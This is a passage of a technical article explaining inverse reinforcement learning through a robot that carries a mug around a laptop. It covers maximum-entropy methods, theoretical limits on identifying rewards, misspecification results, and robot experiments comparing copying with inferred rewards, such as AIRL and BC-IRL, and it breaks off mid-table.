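Changing θ changes the first term at the rate β f(demonstration). The slope of log Z is the sum of β f · exp(β θ·f) over all trajectories, divided by Z. Since exp(β θ·f)/Z is each trajectory's probability, that is just β times the average feature totals the model expects. So

gradient = β × (demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals)

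If the demonstrator shows less closeness than the model predicts, the program increases w, the weight of the penalty on closeness. With w = 0 and β = 0.01, the model predicts a nearly straight path with an average closeness of 29.6 cm. The demonstration's closeness is only 10 cm, so w must rise. At w = 40 the predicted closeness is 7.6 cm, so w must fall. The predicted and demonstrated values match at w = 32, where the arc's probability is 0.80 instead of 0.72. When actions have predictable results and the reward is a weighted sum, the log-probability has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

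Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described routes with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. These predictions shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real routes, compared with 72.4 per cent for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The best rival method of inferring rewards reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from inferring a reward at all, and only about one percentage point came from this model of the human. The destinations varied from trip to trip, but the roads were the same in training and testing.

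The simple formula can predict the wrong choice when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer describe a traveller who can take a long, safe route to a reward of 1 or a shortcut that half the time ends in a reward of −100. The formula treats the lucky outcome almost as if the traveller could choose it, with a small penalty of log 2 (about 0.7). If the traveller is impatient enough, it predicts the shortcut, although the safe route is always better on average. Maximum causal entropy (the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Gleave and Toyer) corrects this by spreading probability over the person's choices while leaving the probabilities of chance events unchanged.

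### The paths the person could have taken

The maximum-entropy estimate was 32, while the strict model gave exactly 40. Part of the difference comes from β, but most of it arises because the person could choose any detour in the strict model and only one of three in the noisily rational model. The table shows the effect of changing either assumption, with the same 20 cm arc as the demonstration in every row.

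| Detours the model allows (cm) | β | Probability of the 20 cm arc if w = 40 | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 30 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 53 |
| 0, 20, 30 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 32 |
| 0, 20, 30 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 40 |
| 0, 20, and three nearly identical arcs at 30 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 29 |
| 0, 20 | 0.01 | 0.98 | no upper limit |

Adding a 10 cm detour to the options raises the estimate from 32 to 40, because the person has now turned down a smaller detour. Removing the 30 cm detour makes the estimate rise without limit, because there is no longer any evidence that the person found a wider berth too much trouble. At β = 0.1, the best fit of 30 is less precise than it looks, because any w from 25 to 45 gives the arc a probability above 0.99.

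These differences affect the robot's behaviour. If a robot inferred w = 32 from three detours and then planned with every detour available, it would pass 16 cm from the original laptop, closer than the person did.

The row with three nearly identical arcs shows a subtler problem. The model counts one option three times, although nothing about the person has changed. Applying the formula to actions instead of whole paths changes the counting again. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model divides the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The action model's probabilities change on the way back because the roads branch differently in that direction.

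A mug can follow any curve, so nobody can list all the alternatives. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating Z the main computational challenge. On a road network or a grid, a program can compute Z without listing the paths. It works backward from the destination, adding up the exponentials for every continuation from each junction. It then works forward to find how often the person would use each road under the model.

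A cruder way is to shorten the list. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fixed set of reasonably good routes. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generates a limited number of feasible trajectories for each car and sums over those. The table suggests that such lists should be checked as carefully as the features, because leaving out one wide arc can remove the upper limit on a weight.

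The third way is to sample trajectories, as guided cost learning (2016) does. It draws them from a policy and weights each one by exp(reward) divided by the probability of drawing it. If the policy draws 30 cm arcs three times too often, the division cancels the excess. The estimate is poor when the policy rarely draws high-reward trajectories, so the program improves the policy a little after every change to the reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method.

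### What the method costs, and how researchers cut the cost

Someone has to choose the features, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a well-known helicopter flight project used 24. A slightly wrong list may do little damage. Abbeel and Ng show that their policy's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest part of the true reward that the features miss. They also note that a separate feature for every situation and action could express any reward. But such a list would not help the mug robot, because it could not use the weight for one spot on the desk to judge a spot the mug never visited.

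The robot also needs a model of the dynamics, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. According to the survey, the classical method assumes these probabilities are fully known. Whenever the reward weights change, the program has to plan again to predict what the person would do.

Neural networks reduce the work of designing features. *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) predicts the paths of off-road vehicles using a network that computes the reward of each place from its features. The gradient is still demonstrated visits minus expected visits, passed back through the network, and the program still has to solve the whole planning problem after every update. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to such rewards, but the program can still search for the reward that makes the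 demonstrations most probable, and this seems to work well in practice.

Sampling removes the need for a written model of the dynamics, because the program can try actions in a simulator or on the robot and observe the results. Adversarial training also does away with the sum Z. It trains a policy alongside a classifier that learns to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The policy earns reward for actions that the classifier takes for the demonstrator's, and the two improve in turns, without planning to completion each time. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the classifier puts the probability that an action came from the demonstrator at

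exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the probability that the policy would take that action and f is the learned score.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier can't tell them apart, so it outputs one half and f equals log π. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a noisily rational demonstrator, f then measures how much better an action is than the demonstrator's other options in the demonstrated scene. For the mug, f could encode "swing right at this point" instead of "stay away from the laptop". Recovering a reward that doesn't depend on the scene takes further assumptions, and even then more than one reward may fit.

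GAIL, another adversarial method, trains the learner to visit each situation and take each action there as often as the expert does. It is a good way to train a policy, but matching those frequencies on the original desk doesn't by itself give the robot a cost function to use when the laptop moves.

Competent behaviour is weak evidence that a program has learned the right reward. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding from Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose trial ends when it falls. A fixed reward for every moment before the trial ends is enough to make the robot look skilled, whatever the demonstrations contained. They add that some implementations accidentally introduce a similar bias because their networks can only output positive rewards.

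The approach is in use outside simulators. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it important in many areas of robotics and quotes a 2025 assessment of its "great success" in predicting trajectories for self-driving vehicles. Some newer systems drop the human model and learn to score progress from images. One method in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) rewards a robot for making the current video frame more like the final one. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes that such scores can be used to judge an attempt without requiring the robot to behave as the demonstrator did. That would suit a robot that has to reach the coaster by a new route, but an image of the mug on the coaster does not show how far the coffee stayed from the laptop on the way.

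## Theoretical limits on recovering the reason

The robot could estimate how much the person cared about the laptop only because an engineer had already decided that the reward function should penalise detours and closeness to the laptop. Without that decision, many reward functions fit the same arc. Some are harmless variants of one another, but others would make the robot carry the mug over the keyboard once someone rearranged the desk.

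### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward that gives every path the same score. A person with this reward is indifferent, so every path, including the 20 cm arc, is optimal for them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Ng and Russell with this observation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that watching the person in more settings can't rule out this reward, because an indifferent person may do anything in any setting.

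The noisily rational model handles indifference better. It predicts that an indifferent person takes each of the three detours (0, 20 and 30 cm) a third of the time, while a person with w = 40 takes the 20 cm arc 72 per cent of the time. If a person separately chose the 20 cm arc ten times, the evidence would favour w = 40 over indifference by more than 2,000 to 1.

Adding the same number of points to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Amin and Singh compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars.

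Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each position a score, and add this amount to the reward for every step from position s to position s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the additions cancel along the path, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the coaster in centimetres, and the mug starts 60 cm away. The person gains a point for every centimetre the mug moves closer and loses one for every centimetre it moves away, so every path to the coaster earns the same 60 extra points. The robot can't tell whether the person enjoys the mug getting closer or only wants it to arrive, but it doesn't need to, because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged whatever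 the physics, as long as γ stays the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a larger family of rewards that fit, and this one can do harm. They consider a person who chooses noisily in the maximum causal entropy sense, and a learner that knows the physics and exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. For any function v that assigns a value to each situation, exactly one reward produces this behaviour and gives the situations those values:

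f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v(s′))

π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and λ sets how noisy the choices are. On a desk with 100 positions and four possible moves, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The behaviour fixes only 300 of them, because the four probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so 100 remain free however long the robot watches.

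The last term averages over where each action leads on the original desk, so a reward of this form can still reflect that desk's physics when the robot is in a new setting. The robot may treat pushing to the right as good in itself, when it was good only because of where the push took the mug. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

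### The laptop or the habit

The mug example has a rival explanation of this harmful sort. For detours between 0 and 30 cm in the demonstrated scene, the cost of avoiding the laptop is

d² + 40(30 − d) = (d − 20)² + 800

A person who likes a 20 cm detour and doesn't care about laptops has the cost (d − 20)². The two costs differ by 800 for every path, so each path has the same probability under both, whatever β is. More demonstrations in this scene would therefore not help the robot tell which of the two costs the person has.

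A demonstration in another setting can distinguish them. The table gives the probability of the path that a laptop-avoider would most likely take, with the wall still on the left, the same three detours and β = 0.01.

| Setting | Demonstrated detour | Probability if avoiding the laptop | Probability if a habit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the line | 20 cm | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Laptop 10 cm to the left | 20 cm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
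| Laptop 10 cm to the right | 0 cm | 0.98 | 0.013 | 74 |
| Laptop gone | 0 cm | 0.98 | 0.013 | 74 |

If the robot initially assigns the two explanations equal probability, one straight-line demonstration with the laptop removed raises the probability of laptop avoidance to nearly 99 per cent. If the person still swings 20 cm wide with the laptop removed, the evidence favours the habit by about 40 to 1.

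So the robot needs to see demonstrations in settings where the two explanations predict different arcs. It learns almost nothing if the laptop is moved to the left, because both explanations still predict the same arc. Removing the laptop lets the robot distinguish between them, but it still can't tell whether the person avoids only laptops or all electronics.

### How many settings are enough

One extra setting was enough for the mug because there were only two explanations to compare. Amin and Singh asked how many settings a learner needs when any reward is possible. If the learner can choose any physics for a fixed list of situations and actions, and the person it watches always behaves optimally, a small (logarithmic) number of settings is enough to recover the reward, apart from its units and an added constant. Real experimenters have a limited choice of settings, and for them, always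 picking the one expected to give the most information is close to the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to a series of tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

For the noisily rational person, Cao and colleagues show that two settings can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Noise helps because the learner can infer from the frequency of each mistake how bad the person thinks it is, whereas a perfect chooser's behaviour shows only which option is best. The two settings must have different discount factors or sufficiently different physics, so repainting the desk would not help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Each setting has its own family of shaped rewards that fit the behaviour there. If the two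 families share a reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant, the learner can't rule it out.

Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give a condition that a designer can use to check whether two particular settings are enough to identify the reward. They also study when a reward that remains ambiguous is still enough to produce the best behaviour in a third setting. This second question is more relevant to a robot that only has to act well on the next desk.

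According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that a reward learned in one setting transfers only to settings that depend on much the same aspects of the reward as the first one revealed. Villin and colleagues split the robot's loss in a new setting into two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new setting but that none of the training settings reveal, so more demonstrations in those settings can't reduce it. If the laptop never moved during training, the confusion between laptop and habit belongs to the second part.

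Their theorem assumes a finite list of situations, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a noisily rational person with a known β. Under these assumptions, it supports a practical method in which the learner requests the next demonstration wherever it expects to learn most. In simulated mazes, a learner using this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could still reach. Removing the laptop from the desk is informative for a similar reason.

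Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study robots that learn from demonstrations in one setting, such as a test track, and must work in another, such as city streets. They choose one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations by fixing a normalisation, such as the average immediate reward of a reference behaviour in each situation. An engineer can't use the source data to check whether this choice is right. If the engineer stipulated that moving straight ahead always earns zero, the robot could never learn that doing so past a laptop is bad. The method also needs data that cover the relevant situations, and errors made in the first setting can carry over into the second. Solving for the reward and the new policy together reduces the effect of those errors but doesn't remove the need for a normalisation.

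### Wants and planning errors

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both.

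In the noisily rational formula, the term exp(β · reward) stays the same if β and the reward both change sign. So a person who dislikes having coffee near the laptop and usually picks good paths behaves, in every setting, exactly like a person who loves having coffee near the laptop and usually picks bad ones. For example, both go straight with probability 0.98 when the laptop is gone. No demonstration can be used to tell them apart, including the one that separated avoidance from habit by 74 to 1. A robot that tried to satisfy the second person's supposed preference would carry the coffee straight over the keyboard.

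A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and they show that three absurd explanations come out almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a point for each action that matches the observed behaviour, and the planner always takes the action with the most immediate points.
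- The person loses a point for each such action, and the planner always takes the action with the fewest immediate points.

The proof starts from the fact that any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, since running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. Once a program can generate the behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into any of the three absurd explanations. The sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the signs reversed, that is only slightly longer. A robot that adopted the second absurd explanation and maximised its reward would copy the person.

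These results hold only if the programming language can express the extra steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, arguing that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail. It would have to include, for example, the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-reversal result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

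Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, according to the paper's appendix. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone doesn't help either, because each absurd explanation already has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but it would allow mixtures that are just as absurd.

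Another reply is to look at how the person decides. The paper imagines Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his confident bet. She may want to win and base her decision on the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and base it on his confidence. Her decision is the same either way, but an observer who could follow the steps of her reasoning could tell which is true. With a person, the observer would first have to work out what the signals in the brain mean.

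Another fair objection is that people guess each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption is the usual requirement that β be positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want. This is hard to doubt when someone carries a mug past a laptop. It helps less when people make systematic mistakes, because the robot must then decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The theorem therefore allows a robot to infer rewards if someone supplies an assumption about people that their behaviour can't confirm.

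### A slightly wrong model of the human

Every model of human behaviour is at least slightly wrong, so the size of the resulting error matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of a model's error a designer has to remove. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate extend that work to the three standard models: perfect optimality, noisy rationality with a probability for each action, and maximum causal entropy.

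If the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct and the setting hasn't changed, either of the two noisy models lets the learner rank all possible policies correctly. With the optimality model, the learner can identify the best policies but generally can't rank the rest.

How much error a learner can tolerate depends on its model of the person and on what it needs to learn. A learner that uses the optimality model can tolerate none. One that uses the noisily rational model still finds the best policies if the person takes every action occasionally and takes the best action most often in each situation. Someone who always passes 5 cm too close to the laptop doesn't meet this condition, because their most common choice isn't the best one. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β, and that error does no harm unless an engineer has fixed part of the reward in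 advance, such as the weight on d².

Mistakes about the physics or the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake of either kind can produce an error of about 0.5, roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. Transfer to slightly different physics can fail even more badly, because even with the right human model, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new setting.

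For example, suppose one push in ten makes the mug slip on a dry desk. A reward of 9 points for a slip and −1 point otherwise averages zero per push (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1), so it has no effect on what the person does. The opposite reward, which punishes slips, also averages zero and has no effect. On a wet desk where half of all pushes slip, the first reward averages 4 points per push and the second averages −4. The points can also be as large as we like. With 9,000 points for a slip and −1,000 otherwise, increasing the slip rate from 10 to 11 per cent raises the average reward from zero to 100 points per push.

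The theorems cover every possible reward, so they show what behaviour alone can't guarantee. A prior or a short list of features can exclude the worst cases. For example, a robot with any sensible prior would reject the hypothesis that a person gets 9,000 points when a mug slips. Another result is that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors under any continuous human model, but Skalse and Abate note that the proof establishes this only near the zero reward, where the person hardly cares about anything.

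A newer result from Villin and colleagues is more encouraging. They extend their transfer guarantees to a person who doesn't fit the assumed model, for example because β is wrong, and find that the extra loss is proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal. This is compatible with the earlier theorems because Villin and colleagues measure lost reward and limit the size of the weights, while Skalse and Abate's error measure doesn't depend on that size. Misreading someone who hardly cares produces a large error on that measure but little lost reward. Lazzati and Metelli have also recently proposed selecting rewards that perform well across all the possibilities that fit the evidence.

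### When a reward learner does no better than a copier

One objection is that a robot that infers a reward may do no better than one that copies the arc if the demonstration fits a liking for 20 cm detours as well as it fits a concern for the laptop.

The objection is largely right when the robot has seen only one scene and makes no further assumptions. Suppose the robot gives the two explanations equal weight, the laptop moves 10 cm to the right and the wall is gone. The average penalty is 600 for copying the arc, 600 for going straight and 1,000 for passing 20 cm to the left, which is the best path if the person cares about the laptop. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer another path to copying the arc. After one straight-line demonstration with the laptop gone, the weights become 74 to 1 in favour of the laptop explanation. The average penalties become about 1,184 for copying the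 arc, 795 for going straight and 416 for passing to the left, so the robot goes left.

Villin and colleagues tested the same comparison on random simulated environments with 20 situations and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 settings with new physics. The table gives each learner's loss in the worst of those settings, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). In one group of training settings, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two settings, while in the other, some pairs were much more alike than others.

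| Method | Demonstrations from | Evenly varied settings | Unevenly varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation | Several settings | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, settings taken in turn | Several settings | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, most informative settings | Several settings | 2.86 | 12.63 |

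With demonstrations from only one setting, inferring a reward performed worse than cloning, and GAIL performed worse still, at 26.62 and 96.06. In a separate test where all the settings revealed the same information about the reward, cloning and inferring a reward performed about equally well.

Both imitation and reward learning benefited from variety when the settings were evenly varied. Robust imitation, which learns one policy meant to work under different physics, achieved most of the reward learners' gain, which supports the view that much of the gain can come from varied data. When the settings were unevenly varied, robust imitation did not help, and even the reward learner that took the settings in turn barely beat the policy cloned from a single setting; only choosing the settings carefully gave a clear advantage.

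The reward learners had an advantage in the test because they could plan anew for each setting, while the imitators had to use one policy everywhere. But the test also put the reward learners at a disadvantage, because the reward had a separate feature for every action in every situation, so nothing learned about one situation could apply to another.

The engineer's short list of two features had already ruled out a habit, so the robot could do better than the copier after a single demonstration. That advantage came from the engineer's knowledge of why people swing mugs around laptops. If the person really did have a habit, the same list would make the robot confidently wrong, and copying would have been better.

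Evidence from real behaviour is still limited. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and daily activities in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They warn that a reward that reproduces people's current routes may not predict what they will do when a road closes or a toll is introduced. They find good evidence for planning on large networks, but little for transfer from one network to another.

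## Robot and simulation experiments comparing copying with inferred objectives

In random simulated environments, Villin and colleagues' reward learners outperformed cloning only once they had demonstrations from several settings. Robots face less arbitrary problems. For example, a wall still blocks the way after someone moves it, and this regularity might help a robot that has inferred what the demonstrator wants.

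Researchers have compared copying a demonstrator with inferring the demonstrator's objective since 1997. In most of their experiments, the learner that infers the objective also gets something the copier lacks, such as practice in the new setting or the position of an obstacle, so a better score doesn't always come from knowing the demonstrator's purpose.

### The same movement under different physics

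In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a human-like robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it. The pendulum hung freely from the hand, so the hand had to move back and forth with the right timing until the pendulum stood upright.

The robot first repeated the person's hand motion, and the pendulum didn't get even halfway up. Atkeson and Schaal attributed this to differences in control and physics between the person and the robot. These differences matter a great deal in this task because each swing builds on the one before.

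In the second method, the robot took a reward function from the demonstration, learned a model of the arm and pendulum from its own attempts, and used both to plan a new motion. After each attempt, it could improve the model and plan again. The planner found a motion that swung the pendulum up, and the robot learned quickly this way. A further component, which learned directly from the results of attempts without using the model, helped compensate for slow model learning and for errors built into the model's form.

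This early success is often relevant to arguments for inferring a demonstrator's purpose, but the reward function captured little of that purpose. It penalised departures from the demonstrated movement, and the experimenters tuned part of it by hand. The robot searched for commands that would roughly reproduce the movement with a different body, without working out that the person wanted the pendulum upright.

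In the mug example, this method would help if the robot's arm were heavier than the person's or its grip were looser, because it would find new forces that produce the same 20 cm arc. But if the laptop moved 10 cm to the right, the 20 cm arc would still have the lowest penalty, and the coffee would pass within 10 cm of the keyboard.

The comparison also changed several things at once, since the successful robot had a reward function, a model and practice, while the copying robot had none of them. The experiment is good evidence for replanning with a learned model, but it provides much less evidence about whether a robot can infer why someone moved as they did.

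### Adding obstacles to a copied path

A 2015 study by Ghalamzan, Paxton and colleagues, *An Incremental Approach to Learning Generalizable Robot Tasks from Human Demonstration*, came closer to the mug problem. It had a robot learn sweeping and pick-and-place tasks and then put obstacles in new places. The robot could learn at three levels, with names borrowed from developmental psychology:

- Mimicking extracts one smooth average path from several noisy demonstrations.
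- Imitation encodes that path as a dynamic movement primitive, so the robot can reach a new goal.
- Emulation infers a reward function and plans a path that scores well in the new scene.

The reward at the third level had two parts, one that favoured staying close to the path the movement primitive produced and one that dealt with the obstacles. The demonstrations determined the weight of each part. When the obstacles were in new positions, the emulating robot could leave the copied path to get around them and then return to it.

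The result depends partly on how the levels are built. The average path and the basic movement primitive contain no term for obstacles, so they can't respond to one. The engineers designed the third learner to allow for the possibility that obstacles matter, so it had to learn only how much. The study is a sound and useful test of that narrower ability, because a robot in a kitchen will often have a list of objects from its cameras but no information about how widely a person would pass each one.

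A reward that includes the copied path can also preserve accidents of the demonstration. Suppose we write the cost of a detour of d cm as

(d − c)² + w × closeness

where c is the detour in the copied path and closeness is, as before, how far the gap to the laptop falls short of 30 cm. If the person moves straight across an empty desk, c = 0. A second demonstration, with a 20 cm detour around the laptop, then gives w = 40, and the robot has recovered the cost function from the earlier table.

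If the only demonstration is the 20 cm arc, then c = 20 and the copied path already includes the whole detour. The best-fitting w is therefore 0, and the robot learns that the laptop doesn't matter. To learn that it does, the robot needs to see the person avoid an obstacle by leaving the path that the primitive would have produced.

Even the right w isn't enough if c is wrong. Suppose an engineer sets w = 40 but leaves c = 20, and the laptop moves 10 cm to the right. The robot's lowest-cost path is now a detour of 40 cm to the right, which clears the laptop by 30 cm. For a person who prefers short paths, that detour costs 1,600 points, compared with 1,200 for repeating the old arc and 400 for going around the left. The robot has inferred that laptops matter but still does worse than the copier, because its reward also includes the shape of the old path.

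### Rewards that ignore actions

In the two robot studies, engineers chose most of the reward's form. Neural networks made it possible to learn more of it from data, but a network could also encode the demonstrator's old actions in the reward. To prevent this, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the reward depend only on the situation, not on the action.

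Their method, known as AIRL, is the adversarial one from the section on human models. The score f that its classifier learns can end up measuring how good each action was in the original scene. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two pieces:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount factor. The function g is the reward that the robot will keep, and h accounts for the shaping terms. For example, moving right might be valuable because it leads toward the goal. The function h can account for that value, so that g rewards only the goal itself. After training, the robot discards h and uses g to plan in the new setting.

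If the true reward depends only on the situation and actions have predictable results, perfect training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant. The proof also assumes that the physics connects any two situations through a chain in which the agent could reach both members of each neighbouring pair in one step from the same situation. Conversely, Fu and colleagues prove that a reward which gives the right behaviour under every possible physics can't depend on the action.

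A small simulation with 16 situations and four actions compared two versions of AIRL. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular situation. The version whose reward depended only on the situation recovered this reward, and its policy remained optimal when the experimenters changed the physics. The version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random after the change.

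Two larger simulations tested transfer. In the first, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going around the left side of a wall, and the wall then moved so that the only way through was on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each reward-learning method trained a new policy in the changed setting, while GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, reused its original policy unchanged. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

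| Method | Maze with the wall moved | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the situation | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the situation-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The copied policy and the policy trained on the action-dependent reward both kept trying the blocked route. In the ant test, the new policy turned the body to face forward and crawled on the two hind legs. This gait was not in the demonstrations, where the expert ran sideways on four legs. The policy still scored well below what was possible with the true reward.

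The reward learners had an advantage over the copied policy because they could practise in the changed maze or with the damaged body. But the action-dependent version of AIRL could also practise, and it did no better than the copy in the maze. Practice helped only when the reward didn't lead the agent back to the old route. A reward that ignored actions did not guarantee success either. An older adversarial method used one and scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, because it had learned poorly even in the original setting.

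On standard tests where nothing changed, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, scoring 1,239 and 1,359 on the ordinary ant, for instance. Restricting the reward to situations can lower performance. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward but only 892 with a situation-only one. A demonstrator may care about actions, such as how much force the robot uses, and a situation-only reward leaves out that part of what the person wants.

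Both transfer tests also kept the goal in the same place or direction. Suppose the robot describes the mug's situation only by its position on the desk. A situation-only reward could then penalise the area around the laptop. If the laptop moved, the penalty would stay where it was, and the robot would avoid an empty patch of desk. To prevent this, the reward would need to depend on the distance between the mug and the laptop. A situation-only reward could also encode a habit, by giving a high score to positions 20 cm to the right of the straight line. Leaving actions out of a reward handles a change in physics, but it doesn't identify which objects the person was responding to.

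### Rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely

A reward can ignore actions and still be too specific. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this problem in several maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL.

Feature-matching methods infer a reward by adjusting it until the model's average feature totals match the demonstrator's. If the features are few and general, such as distance from the goal, changing the reward in one place also changes it elsewhere. A flexible neural network can instead give high scores to places on the demonstrated paths and low scores everywhere else. This separates the demonstrations from other behaviour very well, but it gives a robot that starts off those paths no indication of which way to go.

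Szot and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a point had to reach the centre of a square. Four demonstrations started from the corners, forming an X. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X and uniformly low between its arms. They then started the point between the arms and trained a new policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on AIRL's reward ended an average of 0.53 from the centre, compared with 0.04 for their own method, BC-IRL. For a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that computed its sum over trajectories exactly, the average distance was 0.36, so poor approximations weren't the only cause. The averages cover only three training runs, and AIRL's results varied widely between runs.

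AIRL's reward was highest near the centre, and with three times as much practice the policy came within 0.08 of it. The reward therefore specified roughly the right goal but gave little help in reaching it from a new direction.

BC-IRL changes the test that a reward has to pass. Instead of asking whether the reward separates the demonstrations from other behaviour, it asks whether a policy trained on the reward would act like the demonstrator. The program works at two levels. At the inner level, it improves the policy a little according to the current reward:

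θ′ = θ + α∇J

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, J for the total reward the policy earns, and ∇J for the direction of change that increases J fastest. The constant α sets the size of the step. At the outer level, the program compares the improved policy with the demonstrations:

loss = average of (action chosen by the new policy − demonstrated action)²

It then works backward through the policy update to find how changing the reward would have changed the policy, and adjusts the reward to reduce the loss. The two steps alternate.

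To illustrate one round with the mug, let the policy be a single number, the detour d, which starts at 0 cm, and let the candidate reward be −(d − c)² with c = 10. With a step size of 0.25, the policy moves from 0 to 5 cm, which is 15 cm short of the demonstrated detour of 20 cm. A larger c would have moved it further, so the program increases c. Repeating this brings both c and the detour to 20.

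In the larger problems, the policy explores while it learns, and the reward has to guide it from places the demonstrator never visited. This is why BC-IRL's reward in the square looked like a bowl centred on the goal. In the mug calculation, however, the program learned a reward that favoured 20 cm detours, because the candidate reward had no term for the laptop and matching the demonstrated actions more closely couldn't add one.

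The main robot test used a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints. In 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for points inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The experimenters then drew goals from larger cubes that extended away from the first. An attempt succeeded if the hand came within 10 cm of the goal. The percentages of goals inside the original cube follow from the cubes' volumes, and the other figures are success rates.

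| | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals inside the original cube | 51% | 13% | 5% |
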